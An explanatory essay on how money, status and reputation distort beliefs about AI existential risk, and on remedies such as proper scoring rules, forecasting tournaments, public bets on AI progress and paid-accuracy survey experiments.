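# Institutional remedies for incentive-distorted belief about AI risk

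## How incentives distort belief, and how accuracy can be measured

Some AI researchers and company leaders believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Others consider the danger remote or imaginary. Many people on both sides have money, status or a public record at stake. Institutional remedies are arrangements meant to keep such interests from distorting belief. They include bets, scored forecasts, predictions written down in advance, studies that opponents design together, anonymous surveys, financial disclosure, independence rules and appointed critics. Much of the experience with them comes from medicine, auditing, politics and psychology rather than AI.

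A remedy works if it makes beliefs more accurate, which is not the same as making them milder or more alike. Suppose one camp puts the risk at 1 percent and another at 50 percent, and both settle on 20 percent to end an unpleasant argument. If the evidence supports 1 percent, the first camp has become less accurate.

Even careful people disagree widely about AI risk. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 participants, some of them specialists in particular risks and others superforecasters, generalists who had been accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4 percent and the specialists at 3 percent, where "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The two groups had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best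 arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially shifted the other's views. Interests might explain part of that stalemate, but so might honest differences in what people know, and the forecasts alone are not enough to separate the two.

### Where an interest can act

An interest can do its work before anyone weighs any evidence, through the choice of people and of questions. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI company could accept a significant extinction risk in exchange for revenue even if virtually every employee would prefer the opposite. One way is to hire people whose sincere beliefs already suit the company. Nobody in that story lies or reasons badly. (The essay proposes a mechanism; it does not measure one.)

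The same sorting can happen on the worried side. A grantmaker who thinks catastrophe is likely will tend to fund research on how it would happen, and to attract applicants who think that question is worth a career. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT, wrote that its organizers had apparently picked experts for having a respectable publication on catastrophic risks. People who think such risks are silly probably write fewer papers about them, so this criterion may have favored worried experts.

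Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing it. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes the wish to be accurate from the wish to reach a particular conclusion. People with the second wish search memory for facts and rules that favor the conclusion they want. A student who hopes to do well recalls past successes more readily than failures, explains to herself why her personality suits academic work, and feels that she has considered the matter fairly. She does not notice that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. In Kunda's account, people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits," and strong contrary arguments often force them to give way. This suggests that motives can influence belief more when the evidence is thin and respectable arguments point in several directions,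 as they do with AI risk.

A comment under *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* says that employees often think their firm's survival lowers the overall risk, because a powerful firm can advocate good policies and demonstrate cheap safety measures that a rival would not bother with. The commenter adds that it is unclear how incorrect this reasoning is, and it may well be right. Still, an employee who holds shares in the firm has more reason to accept the argument than to look for its weaknesses, which is the worry behind another LessWrong post, *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*. Incentives can also bias the companies' opponents. An advocate whose salary and friendships depend on the danger being real can interpret an uneventful year as the calm before the trouble, and a skeptic who has published doubts for a decade can dismiss a startling new system as more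 hype. Because neither interpretation is absurd, a person's motives can determine which one they accept.

Finally, an interest can affect what people say in public, whatever they think in private. A remedy may change only a person's stated belief (what they report) or only their held belief (what they think). *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a skeptic's essay, lists several rewards for voicing fear: regulation that burdens competitors, attention, and investors who conclude that a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Companies also have an obvious reason to play down danger, since frightened customers and regulators cost them money. And a public skeptic who concedes a point loses face.

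From outside, it is hard to tell a distorted belief from a distorted statement. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accuses some past inventors of deluding themselves. One was the engineer Thomas Midgley Jr., who got lead poisoning from lead he insisted was safe. If he had only been lying, he would presumably have avoided exposure. The same page concedes that many heads of AI companies are different because they openly acknowledge that smarter-than-human AI is a threat. So even people with some of the most money at stake do not always deny the danger.

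### Why a motive does not show a belief to be false

Nearly everyone in the debate about AI risk has a motive for their position. Safety researchers can be accused of needing the risk to be large, and developers of needing it to be small. Someone who knew nothing about AI could make either accusation. Because a motive can be found for any belief, finding one gives little help in deciding which belief is true.

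A speaker's motive affects how much a listener can learn from what they say. Suppose a company's head of safety has a 95 percent chance of announcing that a model is safe if it is, and a 90 percent chance if it isn't. The announcement multiplies the odds of safety by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a listener who started at 50 percent should end near 51. The announcement is almost worthless as evidence, but that is no reason to conclude that the model is unsafe. Discounting a biased speaker leaves the listener about where she started, and she then has to look at the arguments.

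There is also a standing difficulty in proving that motive was at work at all. Kunda recounts how critics in the 1970s reinterpreted the experiments on self-serving belief without any reference to desire: perhaps people reached flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, given what they already believed. The same reply is open to everyone in the AI debate. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence," the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Someone who has never met a central argument for the danger needs no financial interest to be unmoved by it. (Then again, people may avoid reading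 what they would rather not believe, so unfamiliarity does not rule motive out.)

### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers need to measure accuracy to tell whether a remedy improved it, but a single probability forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives an event a 10 percent chance and it happens, her estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and an unlikely event occurred.

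One solution is to collect many forecasts and check calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 75 percent, about three quarters happen. Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts, 30 of which came true:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
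| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster is well calibrated in the middle of the probability range but poorly calibrated at the bottom, where a quarter of the "impossible" events occurred. Accuracy also requires distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Because 30 of the 64 events occurred, anyone who answered "47 percent" to every question would have had nearly perfect calibration without indicating which events to expect. A remedy that pushed everyone toward middling probabilities could therefore improve calibration while making forecasts less informative.

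The Brier score captures both properties. It is (*q* − *y*)², where *q* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10 percent scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a forecast of 40 percent scores 0.36. If it does not, they score 0.01 and 0.16. Kolassa's forecaster averages 0.199 over the 64 questions, whereas the person who always answers 47 percent would average 0.249.

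The square in the formula has a purpose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score for weather forecasts that would not tempt forecasters into "playing the system," that is, announcing something other than what they expected because it scored better. (His original version adds up the squares for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2, double the scale used here.) Take a forecaster who believes that an event has probability *p* and reports *q*. She expects a score of

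*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which rearranges to (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Nothing she reports can change the second term. The first is zero when *q* = *p* and positive everywhere else, so her best policy is to report what she believes. With a belief of 30 percent she expects 0.21 if she is honest, 0.25 if she says 10 percent and 0.30 if she says zero. A plain distance score, without the square, would corrupt her: she would expect 0.42 from honesty and only 0.30 from claiming that the event was impossible.

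A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. The main alternative to Brier's is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what occurred. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) review many such rules in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* and warn that the choice of rule matters, because different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

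The guarantee holds only if the forecaster cares about nothing except the score. Suppose that reporting a probability of *q* also earns her a benefit of *b* × *q* for sounding alarmed, in the same units as the score. If she believes the probability is *p*, her best report is now *p* + *b*/2. With *b* at 0.2, she reports 40 percent when she believes 30. A reward for sounding calm lowers her report in the same way. Even if she cares only about the score, a proper rule only makes her report what she believes, so if her motives have already distorted that belief, she will honestly report the distorted one. Scoring her over a long series of questions can then reveal the error and give her a reason to correct it, but only if the outcomes become known.

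### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

The most important forecasts in this debate, those of catastrophe by 2100, cannot be scored today, and if the worst happens nobody will be rewarded for having foreseen it. Even survival would be little evidence of whose forecast was better, as Astral Codex Ten points out. If humanity reaches 2100, the specialists' 3 percent will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.4 percent will score 0.000016. But both groups considered survival very likely (97 percent against 99.6), so it would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03.

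Dishonest forecasts of small probabilities also incur little penalty. A forecaster who believes 3 percent but says 0.4 percent to avoid looking foolish adds less than 0.001 to her expected Brier score. Saying 10 percent when she believes 40 adds 0.09, over a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score narrows that ratio to about nine, which is a reason to prefer it for rare events, but like the Brier score, it can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

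Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think the absence of feedback affected the XPT results. Participants most convinced of AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the long term but not the short term, as we would expect if people search more freely for confirming evidence when they risk less embarrassment. But the pattern also fits a sincere belief that AI will be fairly harmless until it becomes very powerful, so it is suggestive evidence at best.

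Forecasts can be scored even when there is no outcome to check them against. In reciprocal scoring, forecasters earn credit for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions that had answers, and people randomly assigned to it were as accurate as people working under an ordinary proper scoring rule. This is encouraging, but on questions about extinction, forecasters who all made the same mistake would still earn full credit.

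Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on these estimates at all. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) were answering different critics in *False Dichotomy Alert*, but their reply applies here. They argue that governments must choose which threats to spend money on, that those choices rest on probability judgments whether or not anyone writes them down, and that unwritten judgments are harder to improve. This seems right, but it is a better reason to try to improve the estimates than to trust the current ones.

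Nobody can check directly whether a remedy improves beliefs about catastrophe, so the evidence has to be indirect. Near-term questions about AI cover the same subject and involve many of the same people. They can show who anticipated a benchmark result, and whether bets or scoring improved the forecasts. It is unclear whether that skill carries over to judging catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, checked the 38 XPT questions (of 172) with known outcomes and found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. Tetlock and colleagues, who have more reason than most to defend forecasting tournaments, say that superforecasting succeeded on questions about events that experts had considered 10 to 90 percent likely. They expect the gains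 to fall toward zero as events become rarer, but say nobody knows how rare an event must be before the gains disappear.

The XPT could also have missed a real link, because noisy accuracy scores pull any correlation toward zero. It takes about 100 questions to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and the XPT scores are based on only 38, spread over AI, climate, nuclear weapons and biology. The next wave of questions resolves in 2030.

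Laboratory experiments that pay for accuracy, or create some other pressure to be right, can show that a procedure causes less biased judgment, because they have random assignment and a known right answer, which the AI debate lacks. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their views to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they learned of this before they saw the evidence. Being told afterwards made no difference, which counts against any remedy aimed at people who have been reading about AI for ten years. In another experiment, people who expected to justify themselves judged worse, because irrelevant information led them to make more moderate predictions. Laboratories also cannot reproduce the pressure on someone whose career, fortune or friendships depend on one answer.

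Other professions have those stakes. Auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit, and drug companies sponsor enough trials of their own products for researchers to compare sponsored trials with others. Such records show how these interests affect experts over years and what happens when the rules change. But they often measure only how experts with a stake differ from those without one, not who was right. Auditing also differs from forecasting AI risk. An auditor applies an established method, and a bankruptcy may eventually expose a bad audit. A rule that works because auditors fear exposure could do much less for forecasts of a catastrophe, where forecasters face no comparable threat.

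## Public bets between named people

People who forecast the effects of AI rarely face the exposure that auditors fear, but they can create something similar by betting. Two people who disagree choose a test, each promises to pay if the other is right, and both put their names to the terms.

### Why a wager might make people more honest

In *Could Gambling Save Science*, the economist Robin Hanson (1990) argued that academics are rewarded mainly for telling a good story, whether or not it is right. Publications, grants and tenure depend on what other insiders think today, and a scholar who is proved right in twenty years may have lost the job by then. Hanson wanted scholars to stake credit on their claims, so that they would lose some when wrong and gain more from backing an unpopular truth than from agreeing with everyone. Bets already work this way. In one he found from about 1651, physicians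 shut out of the British medical schools offered to bet their rivals 300 florins. Several hundred patients would be divided by lot, each side would treat half, and the two sides would compare the number of funerals.

Hanson's main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. Suppose Wegener had offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying that he had at least a 20 percent chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to accept the bet or leave that estimate unchallenged. Hanson thought they could not have suppressed Wegener by ignoring or ridiculing him, but another of Hanson's cases suggests otherwise. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of the weather, was winning 80 percent of some 25 bets a month against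 a bookmaker who used the official forecasters' odds, yet the forecasters refused even token bets with him. This is one reason to want an open market, as Hanson did, in which anyone can take the other side of a bet.

The slogan "a bet is a tax on bullshit" comes from the title of a 2012 Marginal Revolution blog post by Alex Tabarrok, another economist. Nate Silver, an election forecaster whose blog the *New York Times* carried, had offered to bet one of his critics, and the newspaper's public editor disapproved. Tabarrok replied that betting costs bluffers more than it costs honest people, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. Because a bet might give Silver a stake in who won, Tabarrok proposed that the newspaper bet part of Silver's salary at the odds his model implied, choose the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election.

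The random choice removes Silver's interest in the result, but it also removes the penalty for bluffing. Suppose he believes Obama has a 60 percent chance of winning but announces 75, so that a contract paying $1 on an Obama win costs 75 cents. He loses 15 cents on average if he buys the contract and gains 15 if he sells it, so he breaks even on average if a coin toss decides. A well-informed critic who could choose the side would make him buy every time, so letting the critic choose is the better test of honesty.

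### Turning a claim into a wager

A claim that AI will transform the economy is too vague to bet on. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen on whether AI would soon bring explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the resolution criteria, which decide who wins. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached at least a year earlier.

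The bettors then closed loopholes. Because they measure growth from the peak, a rebound from a recession does not count. Only humans count as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population. If a figure is between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, they will wait for the government's third estimate. Later revisions cannot reopen a settled bet.

They then agreed on odds of 4 to 1, with total stakes of $240,000 against $60,000. The published figure will settle the bet unless there is a dispute or the statistical series ends, in which case a neutral arbiter, not yet chosen, will decide.

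Some bets require much more judgment to settle. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* records a December 2024 bet between Gary Marcus, a scientist and noted skeptic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to perform 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing Pulitzer-caliber books and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. A panel acceptable to both will decide with broad discretion, and it may credit a task that no system has performed if the judges consider it feasible at modest cost. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a $5,000 bet that he will judge himself. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it plausible that one of several dramatic economic changes happened by the end of 2044.

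Precise wording prevents arguments about who won a bet, but it can make the result less informative. Caplan won a bet with the commentator Mark Steyn about withdrawals from the European Union because the United Kingdom was still formally a member on 1 January 2020, though it was due to leave at the end of that month. Caplan reported in *Steyn on our EU bet* that Steyn accepted he had lost. The win is not evidence that Caplan had superior insight into British politics.

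### The beliefs that odds imply

Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b* and thinks her chance of winning is *p*. She expects to gain *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*), so taking the bet implies that she thinks her chance of winning is above that level.

In the growth bet, MacAskill's side risks $1 to win $4, which makes sense only if they think the growth has more than a 20 percent chance of happening. Moll and Ho risk $4 to win $1, so they must think the chance is at most 20 percent. The odds do not show how far apart the two sides' estimates are.

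Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so he needs to be about 91 percent confident of winning to break even on average. Marcus needs only about a 9 percent chance, and both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. After 54 forecasters had answered *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* on the public forecasting site Metaculus, they gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. By their estimate, Brundage could expect to lose about $16,000.

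The table also lists three bets involving Matthew Barnett, who has studied AI trends at the research group Epoch AI. In 2022, he and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach at most one of seven milestones by a deadline. In 2023, he bet Caplan on an explosive rise in world output.

| Claim | Bettor who backs it | Risks | To win | Minimum belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US output per head 15% above its previous peak by end of 2033 | MacAskill, Albanie, Cohen | $60,000 | $240,000 | 20% |
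| AI able to do 8 of 10 tasks by end of 2027 | Brundage | $20,000 | $2,000 | 91% |
| At least two of seven milestones by start of 2026 | Tomás B. | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| At least two of seven milestones by start of 2030 | Nathan Helm-Burger | $1,500 | $500 | 75% |
| World output 30% above its previous yearly peak by start of 2043 | Barnett | $500 | $2,000 | 20% |

The minimum probability implied by taking a bet can be far from what the bettor believes. When Barnett made the 2030 bet, he said he expected to lose, but he thought his chance of winning was higher than the 25 percent he needed for the bet to be worthwhile.

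### When the implied odds mislead

These calculations assume that bettors want the money, expect to receive it, and value a dollar equally whichever way the bet goes. The first assumption fits Marcus and Brundage less well, because they will pay charities instead of each other, and each has pledged to donate his full stake even if he wins. Charities will therefore receive $22,000 whoever wins, and the winner will choose which ones. If Brundage thinks that Marcus's choice would do 80 percent as much good as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $4,000 and winning gains him $400. The ratio is still ten to one, so the implied probability is still 91 percent, but the penalty for exaggerating his confidence is only a fifth as large. In the growth bet, only MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, and he pays cash if he loses.

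Nobody in the growth bet has put money in escrow, so the winners must rely on the losers' concern for their reputations to get paid. Someone betting on fast growth who saw a one-in-four chance of not being paid after winning would need to think explosive growth 25 percent likely, rather than 20 percent, to expect to break even.

A dollar may also be worth less in a much richer world. Suppose it would be worth half as much to everyone involved after explosive growth. At 4 to 1 odds, the fast-growth side should then bet only if it thinks the chance of explosive growth is above one third, and the skeptics can accept if they think it is below one third. The bet therefore implies more confidence from the fast-growth side, and less from the skeptics, than it would if a dollar kept its value. Moll's group indexed the stakes to consumer prices, which protects the winner against inflation but not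 against money mattering less to richer people. Caplan and Barnett tried to address this by setting their stakes in units of the S&P 500 share index because, as Caplan explains in *Explosive Growth Bet*, $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett were right.

Most people also dislike risk. Someone with $100,000 who values every doubling of wealth equally would stake $25,000 to win $100,000 only if she thought her chance of winning was above about 29 percent. With $1 million, her threshold would be 21 percent. So accepting a large bet implies more confidence than the odds suggest, and refusing one is weak evidence of insincerity. Smaller stakes avoid this problem but make bluffing cheap.

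Noah Smith raised a different objection in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). People care about the return on everything they own, so they may bet to insure against a loss. An AI company employee whose shares would become worthless if progress stalled might sensibly bet on a stall even if she thinks one is unlikely. Tabarrok answered, in Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, that most bets are hard to offset because nothing else a person could buy pays out on the same event. That is a good reply for a wager on an exam result, but a weaker one for bets on AI-driven growth, which also affects share prices. Many of the people most interested in AI own those shares.

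### What losers did next

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong claimed a better than 30 percent chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Besiroglu responded with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks.) The bet's seven milestones included a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a score above 90 percent on the MATH set of competition problems, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could wash dishes and put them away. Readers pointed out that the offer did not contradict the post, because someone who puts imminent danger at 30 percent can reasonably decline an even-money bet on related events.

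Later that year an AI system did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many of them were simple, and cut his estimated chance of winning the 2026 bet to 50 percent. He put this down mostly to the test being easier than he had thought, and made his median date for AGI only a few years earlier. His explanation may have been true, though someone protecting a belief would also have given it.

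After reviewing all seven milestones, he wrote on the page for the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that his AI timelines had been "simply too long" and that he had not noticed he would lose the bet if existing trends continued. He moved his median date for AI to transform the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He conceded in March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded that December.

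Barnett changed his mind substantially and said by how much. It is unclear how much the bet contributed, because AI was improving quickly and he would have heard about it anyway. Tabarrok expects the prospect of losing money to make people think more carefully before they make a claim, but Barnett, by his own account, chose the milestones carelessly and checked them properly only once he was in danger of losing.

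Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI will probably destroy humanity, about how smoothly AI would progress. They found it hard to turn this into a bet. The best they could do was the Mathematical Olympiad, whose terms Christiano set out in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than 8 percent to an AI winning gold at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits human contestants face. Yudkowsky gave more than 16. They staked no money. If it happened, Yudkowsky would get "1 bit of epistemic credit," meaning that an observer who had trusted them equally should now trust him twice as much, because he had given the event twice the probability. If it did not, Christiano would gain by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. (He later added that neither man had thought carefully about the question,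 so it would be reasonable not to update much.)

Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to 40, and his probability of a very sudden takeoff from 30 percent to 50. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the gold threshold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). The Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score, while OpenAI relied on three former medalists to grade its answers. Neither system solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. Christiano had put the probability of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent.

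Shortly before the contest, Christiano commented on the prediction-market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, describing the conditions under which he would concede. He also explained his low number, saying that he had overestimated the difficulty of a contest he knew well and that a wish to be consistent had kept his estimate down. He added that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. The explanation is unusually frank, particularly about consistency. After the contest, he confirmed that the event had happened. But the stakes could not force him to raise his forecast for 2040, and by the time of the result one reader wrote that he had lost track of the original disagreement. In the exchange reported in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Michael Vassar, who took the losing side of that separate bet,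 had asked his opponent how winning such bets could get people to update.

Caplan changed his mind about AI while his money was still at risk. As he explained in *AI bet*, he had bet Barnett that no AI would earn A's on five of six of Caplan's economics midterms before 2029, with Caplan doing the grading. ChatGPT had just earned a D. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam, and Caplan reported this against his own interest in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. He suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data, so he tried a new exam. GPT-4 got the highest mark in the class, and Caplan declared it "the real deal" in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*. A few months later, he expected to lose to Barnett but bet him again, this time against explosive growth. He had changed his view of what AI could do in an exam, but he still didn't accept that it would transform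 the economy, which the first bet didn't cover.

### Betting on the end of the world

None of these wagers is about catastrophe itself. A pessimist who bets on human extinction in the usual way can't collect if she wins, so she should refuse such a bet however likely she thinks extinction is.

A bet on human extinction can work if the person predicting it is paid first, so that they can spend the money even if they are right. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100 (Caplan 2017), and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then.

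If Yudkowsky discounts future money at 3 percent a year after inflation, this bet favors him only if he puts the chance of doom above about 27 percent. At that discount rate, a payment of $200 in 13 years is worth 200/1.03¹³, or about $136, today. If he puts the chance of doom at *d*, his expected repayment is worth $136 × (1 − *d*), and he comes out ahead if that is less than the $100 he received. This threshold depends heavily on the discount rate. With no discounting, it would be 50 percent. At 5.5 percent, the $200 is worth only about $100 today, so the deal is fair even if he is certain that humanity will survive. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent.

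Inferring 27 percent from this bet has a further problem. As the economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment, the bet looks like a loan, and an ordinary loan would also go unpaid if the world ended. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at a real rate of 3 percent, he could have received $136 for the same $200 debt. He should have preferred that loan however likely he thought doom was. The prepaid bet therefore implies a minimum belief only for someone who has no cheaper way to borrow.

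Yudkowsky said his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view about when the world would end. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he wanted, at least partly as a joke, to use Caplan's winning streak to keep the world from being destroyed.

In 2026 Greg Colbourn accepted a similar deal, which Caplan (2026) describes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. This would double Caplan's money in less than four years, so Colbourn is paying a real interest rate of at least 19 percent. At a 3 percent discount rate, he gains only if the chance of doom is above about 44 percent. That is a more serious commitment, although access to cheaper credit would undermine this inference too. In the discussion of a larger prepaid bet, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR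 that AI will not kill us*, a participant who was asked about ordinary loans replied that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency worth more than the loan, at about 10 percent.

Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who was borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks people who took the view seriously would. But someone who puts the chance of doom at 40 percent should also see a 60 percent chance of surviving and having to repay the debt. Someone who hopes to prevent the disaster also has reason to keep a good credit record.

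### Who bets, and who refuses

The stakes in most of these bets are small next to the bettors' incomes. One commenter under Caplan's 2017 post mocked the idea of using trivial sums to prove sincerity about the world's weightiest questions. A reader who took up Barnett and Besiroglu's offer for 2030 admitted that the money would hardly affect his next few years, but said he wanted to show that he took his beliefs seriously, so his main stake was his reputation. Barnett also feared that his credibility would "blow up" if he lost. The growth bet is the clear exception, with $200,000 from Ho alone. Tabarrok, in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), said he would side with Moll but thought that neither side was bluffing. On his reading, the size of the stakes does not help anyone decide which side is right.

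In his "Bettor's Oath," which he repeats in *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan promises not to shame a beaten opponent, on the grounds that a losing bettor deserves more respect than people who talk idly without betting. The promise should make people more willing to bet, but it also weakens the reputational penalty for being wrong. Without such restraint, settling a bet can turn into a contest over status. The economist Tyler Cowen complained of this after losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan, and commenters on a post by Caplan (2016) dismissed the complaint as sour grapes because he made it after losing.

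Bettors also choose their opponents and their questions. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post suggested that Caplan was less talented at being right than at finding people willing to make bad bets. Another observed that anyone could build a perfect record by betting against economists who predict hyperinflation. A string of wins is therefore weak evidence of how well a person would do on questions someone else picked. Standing offers open to anyone reduce this problem, since a stranger with better information can accept. Barnett and Besiroglu made such an offer, and Barnett was surprised that so few people took it when the terms turned out to favor the other side. One reader wondered whether people's talk of short timelines matched what they believed. Barnett's kinder explanation was that few people had examined the milestones closely enough to see how easy they were.

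Critics sometimes treat a refusal to bet as an admission that the forecast was not serious. In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, wrote that he should either take their bet or admit that his forecasts were off-the-cuff hunches. He did not reply. When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, Marcus issued a new challenge in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million.

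Marcus and Wadhwa conceded that half a million dollars was "chump change" to Musk. This weakens their inference from his silence, because he had little to gain by winning, and accepting would have given his critics publicity on terms they had written. If a very rich man would ignore nearly every such offer whether or not he meant what he said, his silence is almost no evidence about his beliefs. Less wealthy people can also be reluctant to bet. Asked why people who favor betting don't bet more, Caplan answered that getting people who are wrong to bet is "like pulling teeth" (reprinted in Econlib, 2013). A remedy that depends on volunteers will therefore miss many of the people whose beliefs most need testing.

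## What paying for accuracy does to biased belief

Bets involve only people who agree to make them, but an experimenter can offer anyone money for right answers. If she chooses at random who gets the offer, she can measure its effect. The offer contains no information about the question, so if people answer differently when paid for accuracy, something besides their knowledge was shaping their unpaid answers.

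### Partisan answers and small payments

When Americans are asked in a survey whether unemployment has risen, supporters of the president's party tend to give more optimistic answers than opponents do. The two groups may sincerely believe different things, or some respondents may know the truth, or know that they have no idea, and answer in a way that supports their side. An ordinary questionnaire can't distinguish such insincere answers from sincere bias.

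Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, used payment to separate what partisans believe from what they say to favor their party. In two experiments, small rewards for correct answers shrank the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by about 55 and 60 percent. They also paid people to admit that they didn't know. Without that payment, someone with no idea of the answer has to guess, and a reward for being right gives her no reason to stop guessing in her party's favor.

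Prior and Sood asked respondents about economic conditions, offering some of them money for correct answers and telling others only that accuracy was important. Each approach cut the partisan difference in answers by about half. An appeal to accuracy can't compensate anyone for giving up a comforting belief, so its effect suggests that many people take such a question as a request for their opinion, and answer differently when they understand it as a question of fact.

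In four experiments, 3,364 Americans judged true and false political news headlines. In one of them, 462 people judged 16 headlines each. Those offered up to a dollar for accuracy got 11.0 right on average, against 10.4 for the unpaid group. Partisan bias, meaning how many more headlines people accepted from their own side than from the other, fell about 30 percent, from 1.9 to 1.3. Payment mainly increased acceptance of true headlines that people did not want to hear, from 38 to 52 percent. It had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines that suited them. Payment should have ended any pretense, so many people who said they believed those headlines were probably sincere.

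Paid participants may also have been guessing what a fact-checker would say. To test this, one of the four experiments included an unpaid group who read a short text about the value of accuracy and were promised feedback on their scores. They accepted 44 percent of the unwelcome true headlines, compared with 35 percent in the control group and 49 percent in the paid group. This makes the fact-checker explanation less likely, although people who expect a score might still try to please the scorer.

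In all these experiments, payment made the answers more accurate, but it may have changed few beliefs. A Republican who already knew that unemployment fell under Obama, and says so when paid a dollar, has learned nothing. His accurate answer is still valuable to anyone who relies on it, but the payment does nothing for people who are sincerely wrong.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tried to separate what people learn from what they admit to having learned. They showed respondents invented data on cities that did and did not ban carrying concealed handguns. In one version, crime rose in 223 cities with a ban and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without a ban and fell in 21. The largest number in the table makes bans look harmful, but among cities with a ban, crime rose in about three for every one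 where it fell, compared with about five for every one among cities without a ban. The data therefore favor bans, and swapping the column headings reverses that conclusion.

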